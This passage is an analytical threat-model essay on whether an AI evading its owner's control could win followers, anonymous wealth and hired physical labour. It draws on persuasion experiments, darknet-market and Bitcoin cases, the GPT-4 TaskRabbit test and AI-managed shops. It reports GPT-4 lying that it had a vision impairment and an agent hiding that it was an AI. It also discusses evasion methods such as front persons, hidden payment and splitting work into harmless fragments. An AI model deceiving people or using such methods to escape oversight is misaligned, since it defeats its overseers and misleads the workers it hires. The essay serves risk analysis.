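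The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, and they had good reason to try hard because they were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a first prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
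|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so its figures don't add up to quite the same total as the others. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

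Speed explains much of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

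In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave 6.6 pence more. So AI can persuade people to act as well as to agree, though the sums were tiny.

Most of the effect did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered about their political attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants got another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect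 on what they gave.

Political campaigns would still find this valuable, since voters have to hold an opinion only until they vote, and a campaign can talk to them again the week before. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. Rival campaigns can use AI too, which may cancel out much of the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could then pass to the companies that build the models and decide what they will argue for.

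### Loyalty when it costs something

Changing people's minds is different from gaining followers. The participants risked at most a pound, and nobody tried to talk them out of their new opinion. A follower who helps an AI evade its owner's control might lose his job or go to prison, and his wife, his colleagues and the police would have time to argue with him. Like an officer in a coup, he would also want to know whether the others would stand firm, which he could not learn from fourteen minutes of well-chosen claims.

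The persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. At Mount Shasta, a company agent could probably have made a better case for the plant in a chat window than any one of its opponents, but the residents would have kept meeting those opponents at the school gate for years. The method that makes AI persuasive could also harm its reputation there, because neighbours have time to check its claims and compare notes, while a stranger who never writes again can get away with some false claims among 37.

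An AI might not need people's devotion if it could pay them. Employees often work for companies they dislike because they expect to be paid, and an AI that had paid on time for a year would give its workers good reason to expect the next payment. It could also pay in advance, or leave the money with a third party until the work was done. Pay is a less reliable way to get people to do work that takes courage than ordinary work, and some people would leave if they discovered who was paying them. But most jobs do not require courage, and many people have worked for or invested with someone whose real name they never knew.

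## People who gained wealth or influence only online

Millions of people have put money into Bitcoin, although nobody has established who invented it. An AI system acting through networks would start out much as the inventor did, without a face, legal name or personal history that others could check. People who gained money or followers under a false name therefore offer some evidence of how much wealth or influence such a system could gain. Most of the well-documented cases are crimes, because police and courts collect and publish evidence.

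### Nakamoto's unspent fortune

Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto posted the nine-page design for Bitcoin to a cryptography mailing list on 31 October 2008 and started the currency's ledger in January 2009. For two years he or they wrote code and exchanged e-mails with early developers. The last public post came on 12 December 2010 and the last known e-mail in April 2011, according to *Who Is Satoshi Nakamoto?*. By then Nakamoto had handed control of the code to the developer Gavin Andresen.

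Computers that help maintain the ledger receive new coins as a reward, and in the early days Nakamoto's computers received a great many. He used a new address for each reward, so the total is uncertain. MyBroadband's *The faceless man who is worth over R1.9 trillion* (2025) gives two estimates, 1.096 million and 938,000 bitcoin. Hindustan Times' *Satoshi Nakamoto* (2026) values the coins at about $89 billion in October 2026. The coins seem never to have moved, apart from a few early payments.

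As far as anyone knows, Nakamoto needed no offline help beyond computers and electricity. But a currency with one user is worthless, so he depended on volunteers to run his software. They could read the code to check that it did what he claimed, so they needed to trust him much less than a client has to trust an unknown freelancer.

Several people have claimed to know who Nakamoto was. In April 2026 the New York Times argued that he was Adam Back, a British cryptographer whose earlier work Nakamoto had cited. Unchained reports that the newspaper searched 134,308 posts from three mailing lists, and that three separate analyses of writing style picked Back as the closest match. Such a search always produces a closest match, even if the right person isn't among the candidates. Back shared 67 of the 325 hyphenation errors in Nakamoto's writing, nearly twice as many as the next suspect. Quartz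 (2026) reports that Back denies being Nakamoto and says his decades of work on electronic cash explain the parallels. In *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was undecided, calling the article convincing but "written to be convincing". A columnist at Fortune (2026) attributed the newspaper's conclusion to confirmation bias.

Scott Alexander uses Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, as a lower bound for a superhuman programmer. The comparison is reasonable as a claim about inventing something that others want to use, but much less convincing as a claim about power, because Nakamoto has never tried to use his fortune. Nobody knows whether he is alive or still has the keys to his coins. He also gave up his say over Bitcoin when he left, and other people have decided how to change it since.

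### Two drug markets

Ross Ulbricht made his money online and spent some of it. In 2011 he opened Silk Road, a website where people mainly bought and sold illegal drugs. They paid in bitcoin and reached the site through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017), a federal appeals court ruling, repeats the government's estimate that vendors sold about $183 million worth of drugs there in less than three years. The US Drug Enforcement Administration, in *Ross Ulbricht, A/k/a “Dread Pirate Roberts,” Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2015), put his commissions at more than $13 million. The Daily Dot put them at 614,305 bitcoin, worth just under $80 million when he was caught. The two figures probably differ because bitcoin's price rose between the sales and the arrest.

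Users knew Ulbricht only as Dread Pirate Roberts. He signed his posts with a private key, a secret code that produces signatures anyone can check with a matching public key. The public key stayed the same, so he could build a reputation without giving his real name.

Vendors and postal services did the physical work. A friend helped Ulbricht with the programming, and he later paid a small staff of administrators and engineers. Some of the staff eventually cooperated with the police and let agents take over their accounts, and neither Ulbricht nor the people writing to him knew who the other really was.

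His attempts to get things done offline went badly. To protect the site, he paid $650,000 in bitcoin for five killings and received what appeared to be a photograph of one victim. There is no evidence that anybody died, and prosecutors thought the supposed killer had simply cheated him. An undercover agent also kept for himself about $100,000 that Ulbricht had paid for information about the investigation. Ulbricht had nobody he trusted to check in person what he was paying for. An AI that paid strangers for physical work would have a similar problem, although a delivery of bottles is easier to check than a crime.

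Investigators considered two other men before they settled on Ulbricht. They traced him through an early advertisement for the site, whose author had used the same user name to give out an e-mail address containing Ulbricht's full name. Agents then compared the internet traffic at his home with Roberts's activity on Silk Road. On 1 October 2013 they followed him into a San Francisco library. An agent posing as a member of Roberts's staff asked Roberts to deal with some messages, and other agents arrested Ulbricht while the conversation was open on his laptop. The laptop also held Roberts's private key, a journal about running the site and thousands of pages of chats with employees. At the trial, prosecutors matched Roberts's remarks about a beach in Thailand to Ulbricht's holiday photographs on Facebook. A judge sentenced him to life in prison in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in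 January 2025.

Alexandre Cazes launched AlphaBay in December 2014. When the authorities closed it in July 2017, it had over 350,000 listings, compared with about 14,000 on Silk Road, according to the DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017). The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Cazes, a Canadian in his twenties who lived in Bangkok, ran it with up to ten salaried employees, including a public relations manager.

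AlphaBay had substitutes for most of what makes strangers trust one another. *United States of America v. Alexandre Cazes* (2017), the Justice Department's indictment, describes how new vendors posted a refundable bond, the site held a buyer's money until the goods arrived, and moderators settled disputes. Tens of thousands of vendors accepted these rules from a man they knew only as Alpha02, and most had little choice because no court would enforce a drug deal.

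Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* quotes an official estimate that the site took in about $450 million in bitcoin between May 2015 and February 2017, which would have earned Cazes $9 million to $18 million. According to The Register's *Alphabay shutdown* (2017), he listed his net worth as $23,033,975 in a document on his computer. He spent much of it on houses, cars and a hotel, some of them in his wife's name. These purchases gave him a comfortable life but no obvious influence over anyone outside the market.

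Cazes had used a personal Hotmail address for AlphaBay's business, and it also appeared on another website beside a message in French. According to the government's forfeiture complaint, the address was in the header of the e-mails that welcomed AlphaBay's first users in December 2014, but investigators learned this only two years later. On 5 July 2017 they took the site offline, and Cazes logged in to restart it. CoinDesk's *US Government Seizes Lambo and Crypto Millions from Dead Dark Web Kingpin* describes how officers drove a car into his front gate to bring him outside. They found his laptop open in his bedroom. He died in custody a week later, apparently by suicide.

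### The Bitfinex theft

In August 2016 a thief took 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bitfinex. In February 2022 the American authorities arrested Ilya Lichtenstein and his wife, Heather Morgan, in New York and announced that they had seized more than 94,000 of the coins, by then worth about $3.6 billion. Lichtenstein pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money and admitted that he had carried out the theft. He received five years in prison and Morgan received 18 months.

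Lichtenstein broke into the exchange over the internet, and the theft made him a billionaire on paper, mostly because the price of bitcoin rose. But he had great difficulty turning the coins into spendable money and could use only a small part of it. In more than five years, only about 25,000 coins left his wallet. The Justice Department traced some of them through AlphaBay and other services to accounts the couple had opened in their own names. Agents then searched his online storage under a warrant and found a file with the keys to the rest.

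Some of these fortunes ended up strengthening the authorities. Coin-Turk's *Satoshi Nakamoto, haziran 2026 itibarıyla 1,096 milyon BTC ile en büyük Bitcoin* (2026) puts the US government's holdings at 328,000 bitcoin in June 2026 and lists recoveries from Bitfinex and Silk Road among the sources of those holdings.

### Q and the study of writing style

Whoever wrote the QAnon posts gained followers rather than wealth. The posts, signed "Q", began to appear on the forum 4chan in October 2017 and hinted that President Trump was fighting a secret war against a criminal elite. Many readers came to believe that Q was a senior official. *Who could be behind QAnon?* (Cafiero and Camps, 2023) cites research which found that, apart from their politics, belief in this story was the main thing that people arrested for breaking into the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had in common. The movement also spread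 abroad, and at one point more Telegram messages about it were in German than in English.

Q had help from publicly identifiable people who had audiences. NBC reporters traced the early success of Q's posts to three promoters. Q also depended on a forum, first 4chan and then its competitor 8chan, whose owners could have removed the posts.

Cafiero and Camps tried to identify who wrote Q's posts by stylometry, the measurement of writing style. They collected writings by 13 people whom journalists and others had suggested, including Trump and several of the promoters. They trained a program on how often each person used particular sequences of three characters, such as the "ybo" in "anybody", because writers have little conscious control over these patterns. The program then scored Q's posts in stretches of 1,000 words, each starting 200 words after the last. On texts whose authors were known,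 the method was right more than 97 per cent of the time.

After the move to 8chan, the best match by far was a man the study calls Ron W. For the earlier posts, one analysis matched another man, Paul F., just as clearly. But when Cafiero and Camps left out a book Paul F. had written, he no longer led in the early period. They consider the analysis with the book more reliable, because without it the program relied mainly on his swear words. Two earlier studies had also suggested two authors. But the original photographs that Q posted all seem to have come from one camera, which suggests a single author. Both men have denied being Q. The result also assumes that the real author is among the 13 candidates.

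Stylometry linked the crime novelist Robert Galbraith to J. K. Rowling, who then confirmed that she had written the books. Nobody has confirmed who Q or Nakamoto is, so in their cases style gives little more than grounds for suspicion.

Q influenced the movement, but there is little sign that Q could command it. Q had posted nothing for about a month when the crowd broke into the Capitol. Followers interpreted the cryptic posts themselves, and promoters decided which interpretations to spread. Someone could do a lot to anger a crowd this way, but would have needed leaders at the scene to get it to do a particular thing on a particular day, or to go home.

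### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot built by Andy Ayrey that posts on X, has also been linked to a fortune. In July 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the chatbot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). He called it an unconditional, one-time grant.

In October an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, named after a joke religion in the bot's posts, and sent some of it to the bot's wallet. Another user then encouraged the bot to talk about the coin, according to Index.vn. The bot's posts helped set off a rush of buying that took GOAT's total value above $400 million. The wallet was then worth about $832,000, or about 0.2 per cent of the total, according to IQ.wiki. Index.vn reports that the wallet's value later reached $40 million. Neither site is a strong source,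 and selling the coins might have driven the price down, so the wallet may have been worth less than either figure.

The bot depended on people at each stage:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the first money? | Andreessen |
| Who created the coin? | An anonymous user |
| Who wrote the posts? | The AI |
| Who decided which posts appeared? | Ayrey, who approved them |
| Who controlled the wallet? | Ayrey, who said he would transfer it to a trust |

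Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* calls the description of GOAT as an AI agent's coin only half true. Ayrey has acknowledged that the bot often relied on human discretion. The bot itself contributed text that entertained people enough for them to give it money. Even so, few writers have earned $50,000 from a stranger by posting jokes. But much of the appeal was that an AI had written them, so the case provides little evidence about how an AI would do if it had to pass for a person.

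### Where a name came from

Investigators caught Ulbricht, Cazes and Lichtenstein without defeating Tor or Bitcoin's cryptography, by linking each man's online activity to a personal account, a device, a payment or a place.

| Actor | Gain | Known help from others | What revealed a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamoto | About a million bitcoin, almost all unspent | Volunteer developers and users | Nothing so far |
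| Ulbricht | Commissions of $13 million to $80 million | Vendors, staff, a programmer friend | E-mail address, home internet traffic, laptop |
| Cazes | About $23 million by his own count | Vendors and up to ten employees | E-mail address, laptop |
| Lichtenstein | 119,754 bitcoin, about a fifth of them moved | His wife | Payments to accounts in their names, online storage |
| Q | A movement in several countries | Promoters and forum owners | Nothing certain; writing style suggests two men |

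The three men who were caught all tried to use their money or had to keep a business running, which created new records every day. Nakamoto stopped writing and left the coins untouched, and Q had no known income to collect. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the activities that turn money into power also leave more evidence for investigators.

### Cases nobody knows about

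Judging from famous cases is risky because getting caught is one of the main ways to become famous. Suppose that somebody eventually identifies a share p of all the people who gain a lot under a false name, and that all of those cases become public. Suppose also that the public hears of the others with probability v, as it heard of Nakamoto. The share of publicly known cases that end in exposure is then:

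p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × v)

| True share exposed (p) | Share among known cases if v is 5% | Share among known cases if v is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 18% |
| 30% | 90% | 46% |
| 80% | 99% | 89% |

If the public rarely hears of people who avoid exposure, most known cases will end in exposure even when most actual cases don't. The fact that three of the five human cases above ended in exposure is therefore very weak evidence about p.

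v depends on what the actor is doing. A drug market or a political movement has to attract the public, so a large one can hardly stay unknown, and the evidence about these is fairly good. A thief or an investor doesn't need public attention. Coin-Turk mentions two wallets, holding 92,000 and 78,000 bitcoin, whose owners the analysis firm Arkham has not confirmed. At June prices they were worth about $6 billion and $5 billion. They may belong to ordinary companies, or to people who have lost the keys, but they show that someone can hold billions of dollars without the public knowing who it is. Even the contributor who sabotaged xz became known only because an engineer noticed a fault.

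Some participants also escape when a leader is caught. The AlphaBay indictment refers repeatedly to others "known and unknown" to the grand jury. In 2021 someone using the name DeSnake, who claimed to have been the market's security administrator, reopened it, and no authority has publicly identified him.

The famous cases are also biased in the other direction. Many people have started a cryptocurrency, an illegal market or an anonymous political account and gained nothing, but researchers rarely study them. Nakamoto and Cazes are known because they succeeded on an enormous scale. Such cases may exaggerate how often people are caught, but they certainly make it look easier than it is to become rich or influential anonymously.

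### Traces an AI would share

An AI would lack some of the traces that led to these men, such as holiday photographs, a home internet connection that police could watch and an e-mail address from their youth. It might also not keep the kind of records that became some of the best evidence, since running a market required neither Ulbricht's journal nor Cazes's statement of his net worth.

Other traces do not depend on having a body:

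- *Computers.* The parameters of a leading model need specialised hardware, which somebody owns and supplies with power. An agent's notes and wallet keys also have to be stored somewhere, as Ulbricht's were.
- *Bills and logs.* Somebody pays for the computing, and the company that runs a model can keep records of what it does. Nobody had such a record of Ulbricht's thoughts until agents opened his laptop.
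- *Accounts.* Identity checks apply when an AI wants ordinary money, so it needs an account in some person's or company's name.
- *Helpers.* Employees can cooperate with the police whether their employer is a man or a program.
- *Style.* Copies of one model tend to share habits of wording, which might connect accounts that appear unrelated.

This comparison applies best to an AI acting against its owner's wishes. An AI working for a criminal could also be traced through the criminal's home, habits and old e-mail addresses. If an AI worked for a government, the police might not be looking for it.

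An AI has no body to arrest, which is an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems. Arresting Ulbricht closed Silk Road at once because he controlled it and his laptop held the keys. Police could stop a copy of an AI by seizing the computer it runs on, but a copy elsewhere could carry on if it had hardware and money. They would have to find each computer, and they might not know how many there were. Police have had a similar problem with drug markets, since buyers moved to new ones after Silk Road and AlphaBay closed.

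But a body and a legal name are also useful. Cazes could buy a house, become a citizen of Antigua and marry. If Nakamoto is alive, he could come forward, prove his identity by signing a message with one of his early keys, and hire lawyers to defend his right to $89 billion. An AI could produce the same signature, but no court would recognise it as the owner. Ayrey's plan to put Truth Terminal's wallet into a trust would get around this by giving human trustees legal control.

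## Directing physical work from a distance

Even if trustees held its money, an AI would still need somebody to change the valves at the bottling plant. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a law paper, argues that an AI agent can hire people through online labour platforms and so gain every physical ability a person has, such as driving cars and moving objects. People already run businesses through hired workers, and a plant's owner may live abroad and never have touched a filling line, but he usually has a manager on site whom he trusts. The paper's argument shows what hired people could do for an AI, but not whether they would do it well.

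### What an employer cannot see

Economists call this difficulty the principal–agent problem. The principal wants the work done and the agent does it, so an AI agent that hires a plumber is the principal, and the plumber is the agent. The terms "employer" and "worker" are less confusing.

A worker knows how hard he is trying and what he has found on site, but his employer may not. Suppose an AI pays a plumber to replace a valve by noon. At two o'clock he reports that the pipe was corroded and he needs another day. The AI cannot easily tell whether he is telling the truth, arrived late, or wants another day's pay. A contract could specify who pays for corrosion, but it cannot cover everything a plumber might find.

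Checking the work helps, and the employer can partly make up for weak checks by paying more. Suppose doing the job properly costs the worker c in time and trouble. He gets the wage w unless a check reveals that he skimped, which it does with probability p. Working properly leaves him with w − c, while skimping leaves him with (1 − p)w on average. Working properly is at least as good for him if:

w ≥ c/p

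If proper work costs a worker $40 and photographs reveal half of all bad jobs, the AI has to pay at least $80. If they reveal only one bad job in ten, it has to pay at least $400. This calculation leaves out pride and the hope of further work, which lead many people to do a good job even when nobody is watching.

A photograph can show that a new valve is in place, but not that the plumber tightened it correctly. Online reviews have a similar weakness, because customers usually write them before the first frost tests the joint. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying workers for the measurable part of a job may lead them to neglect the rest. A plumber paid on the basis of photographs has a reason to make the work look neat and may neglect the tightening.

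Distance therefore matters least for short, standard tasks that are easy to check, such as delivering a parcel or photographing a shop front. If one courier doesn't turn up, the AI can hire another the same afternoon. Distance matters most for long, skilled jobs that depend on on-site judgement. A mechanic overhauling a filling line decides every hour what to do next, and a mistake may take months to appear. An employer who lacks the mechanic's skill can pay a second mechanic to inspect the work, though in a small town the two may be friends. Instruments can make some of these jobs easier to check. A pressure gauge connected to the network would reveal a leaking valve within minutes, even if the plumber's photograph didn't show the leak.

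### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person comes from a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. OpenAI published an excerpt from the test in 2023. The model used TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The center's account, *The TaskRabbit example*, describes what the model did and how much help it had.

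The job involved no physical work. The instructions told the model to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher carried out the model's browsing commands by hand. The model wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account about 15 minutes after they began to chat.

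When the model tried to log in, it ran into another CAPTCHA and proposed having a copy of itself solve it. The researcher replaced this idea with a hint that the worker could solve such puzzles. The worker solved one, then asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, a lie nobody had suggested. It gave the worker five stars and a 10 per cent tip before trying the solution to a second puzzle. By then the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

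thinkingaides, in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, objects that few readers learned about the debit card, or that hiring a human was the model's assignment from the start. The objection is fair to the popular version of the story, in which the model thought of hiring someone by itself. The test still showed that a model from 2023 could brief a stranger and answer his questions convincingly. It was less careful as an employer, since it tipped the worker before it knew whether his last answer worked.

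### RentAHuman

People have long accepted small jobs from customers they never meet. Amazon's Mechanical Turk offered such work online from 2005 until it closed in September 2026. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is meant to let AI agents hire people for physical tasks as well. An agent can search for people, post a task, choose an applicant and manage the payment. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports that the site's terms make the person or company behind the agent responsible for its actions and for paying the worker. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but Clubic points out that this number does not show how many people have been paid.

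*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly listed on 20 February. Ninety-nine had arrived through channels meant for software, although people can use them too. Only 14 required someone to be in a particular place. Thirty-seven were marked "completed", but the site recorded no hired worker for 35 of those, which is possible because customers can close tasks by hand. The paper's totals for positions filled contradict each other, so it is unclear how much work people did, and the data do not show what anyone was paid.

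The worker also has trouble checking the employer. One of the paper's two authors applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

Three months later the site had more listings, but there was still little sign of AI employers. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studied 779 tasks listed on 31 May, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. Customers had cancelled 404. Unverified labels on the site attributed 72 tasks to an agent or bot, and these came from only 20 customer names.

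| Requirement | Tasks labelled agent or bot (72) | Tasks labelled human (676) |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 75% | 45% |
| A photograph as proof | 57% | 35% |
| Proof of location | 3% | 12% |

The first column covers so few customers that the differences may reflect the habits of one or two of them. YeckehZaare treats the differences as a hypothesis for a later study. Few customers of either kind asked for proof of location, though many asked for photographs. A photograph usually shows what a place looks like, but an old one would show much the same thing.

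The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says people who run or use AI agents usually post the tasks themselves, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. Four people who offered their services there told the newspaper El País that no AI had ever given them a job. In Budapest, an artist paid someone $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign, though the sign said an AI had hired them. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a Wired reporter's two days on the site. An AI agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

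Someone in Porto walked in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filmed it for nine euros, although the listing gave no reason. Mehta and Deshkumar also found a program that posted tasks asking people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and send the answers directly to the program. A program can check such answers by having several people call the same library. Distance affects short, standard tasks like these least, and the site provides almost no evidence yet about harder ones.

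### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, which had already worked on Project Vend, tested a longer working relationship. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling books, candles and games, and put Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a company credit card.

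The agent did much of the hiring. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, which cites Bloomberg. It also interviewed and chose the shop staff, and did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. But Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time employees work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. If the agent cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages.

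The first dismissal showed how much the agent relied on those people. Stan (2026) writes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was suitable. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lateness is easy to detect in a shop with security cameras, so the agent did not delay because the worker was hiding something. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner.

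Staff can also make up for what a distant manager doesn't know. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm with another agent, which ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. The agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode, according to the company's account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Employees who expect to be at work next week have a reason to point out such a problem, whereas a stranger paid only to put the shopping away might have shelved the eggs and left without mentioning it.

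The San Francisco shop lost about $13,000 in its early months and had not made a profit by August. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed to a report from a visitor who found no customers there. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. The founders say they want to find out what agents cannot yet do. The losses are weak evidence about managing from a distance, because many new shops with a manager on site also lose money.

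| Case | What the AI did | What people supplied | Physical work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test, 2023 | Advertised, chose and instructed a worker | The assignment, account, card, browsing and a hint | None |
| RentAHuman, 2026 | Posted some tasks, number unknown | Most of the tasks, and legal responsibility for the rest | Some short tasks, number unknown |
| Andon Market, 2026 | Hired painters, chose staff, stock and opening hours | Lease, permits, employment contracts, the final say on dismissal | Decorating and the daily running of a shop |

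So an AI can already get a room painted if it has a working payment card and an address to send the painters to. In each of these cases, the people who provided the money and took legal responsibility knew they were dealing with an AI and wanted the experiment to go ahead.

### Laptops in an Arizona house

Criminal cases show how well strangers serve an employer who has to hide. North Korea earns foreign currency by placing computer specialists in remote jobs at American companies, which cannot legally employ them. The workers apply under stolen American identities. The company then mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where somebody has to receive it and keep it connected.

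Christina Chapman did this at her home in Arizona between 2020 and 2023. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. Wages also passed through her accounts, and she sent 49 devices abroad. Agents seized more than 90 laptops when they searched her house in October 2023. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

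Chapman was a reliable recruit. Her tasks were simple, and the people abroad could check them at once by seeing whether the laptop responded. But because she kept so many machines in one house, a single search exposed dozens of jobs. Other workers exposed themselves. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 interviewed an applicant four times by video and checked his background. After it hired him, it noticed that his new laptop had started loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. He turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen identity.

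This is probably the closest human parallel to an AI looking for work under a false name. The North Koreans could sell their skills over a network, but had no legal identity or address in the country where they sold them. They needed little physical help compared with what they earned, which supports the text-and-networks view. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states, so the method had spread well beyond one house, though the total number of farms is unknown.

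### A warehouse fire in London

On 20 March 2024 a fire caused about £1 million of damage at a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held humanitarian aid and satellite internet equipment for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old from Leicestershire, organised the fire for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, after making contact with the group on the messaging service Telegram. He worked with Jake Reeves to find others who would set the fire for money.

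The men achieved the immediate aim, but they were unreliable and careless. Earl went ahead before his contact had approved the date. The contact complained that better coordination would have done more damage, and said that paying for the job was now impossible. One of the men filmed the fire and another left a knife behind. Police also had CCTV footage, and after arresting Earl they found his messages to the contact on his phone, along with plans to attack the businesses of a Russian exile in London. Earl received 17 years in prison and Reeves 12.

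Arson requires little skill, and the contact who ordered it could read about the result in the news. The contact had much less control over the timing and how carefully the men behaved, and those details led to the arrests. However, the British police could arrest only the people in Britain. An employer whom nobody can reach, whether a foreign contact or an AI, loses its recruits when a scheme fails but may be free to find more.

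### Front companies

Many people who would refuse a job from an anonymous stranger would take one from a company. In a case related to Chapman's, American prosecutors said helpers had set up shell companies, with websites and bank accounts, to make the North Korean workers look like employees of real businesses. Ownership-disclosure rules are supposed to reveal the people behind such companies.

Rules on disclosing who owns a company vary between countries. Since 2016 Britain has kept a public register of people who own more than a quarter of a company or control it in some other way, and in November 2025 it began requiring identity checks on them. The United States passed a disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which are the great majority. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that opening ownership registers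 to the general public restricted privacy too much. An official in one country may therefore be unable to find out who controls a company in another. Even a complete register lists only the people a company has named, and one of them may be acting for somebody else.

All these rules are meant to identify a human being. If a business put an AI in charge of a subsidiary, the register would still name the people who owned the business. An AI acting without its owner's knowledge would need a person to stand in for it, either an accomplice or someone it had deceived. Investigators might then assume that this person was in charge and look no further. But he would also be one more person who could go to the police, and he would have the most to lose by staying silent.

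### The chance that somebody talks

Every hire adds to this risk. If each of n hires independently has a chance q of reporting the scheme, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 50 hires and a 2 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Chance that each hire reports | 10 hires | 50 hires | 200 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
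| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Nobody has measured q, and it surely varies with the job. Fifty hires is not many for a physical business. A plant that employs 20 people and replaces five of them each year hires 45 people in its first five years. Lasting loyalty would reduce the number of hires, but an AI that had to keep replacing its staff would have little time to earn it.

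The formula also assumes that the hires decide independently. If all 50 read the same newspapers and always reached the same decision, the chance that any of them reports the scheme would be 2 per cent, the same as for one hire. A report also has to reach someone who acts on it, and if the police follow up only one in five, the 64 per cent falls to about 18 per cent. But people can also expose a scheme without meaning to. The men in Leyton left behind enough evidence that none of them had to go to the police.

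### Fragments and the people who join them

An AI could try to keep q low by giving each worker a fragment of the job that looks harmless. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that people on RentAHuman see only a task description, not the purpose behind it, and that the site labelled nearly every customer in their sample as human. To fit out a building without revealing what it was for, an AI could have one person collect a pump, another store it and a third drive it to the site, and none of them would have anything to report. The walk outside Porto's city hall suggests that some people will not ask what a task is for.

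The parts still have to fit together. The pump may be too large for the pipe, or the lorry may arrive a day before the crane. Somebody has to notice, decide what to do and explain it to the others. The person best placed to do this is on site and can see what they are building. Dividing the work means that fewer people understand each part, but it increases the need for people who understand how the parts connect.

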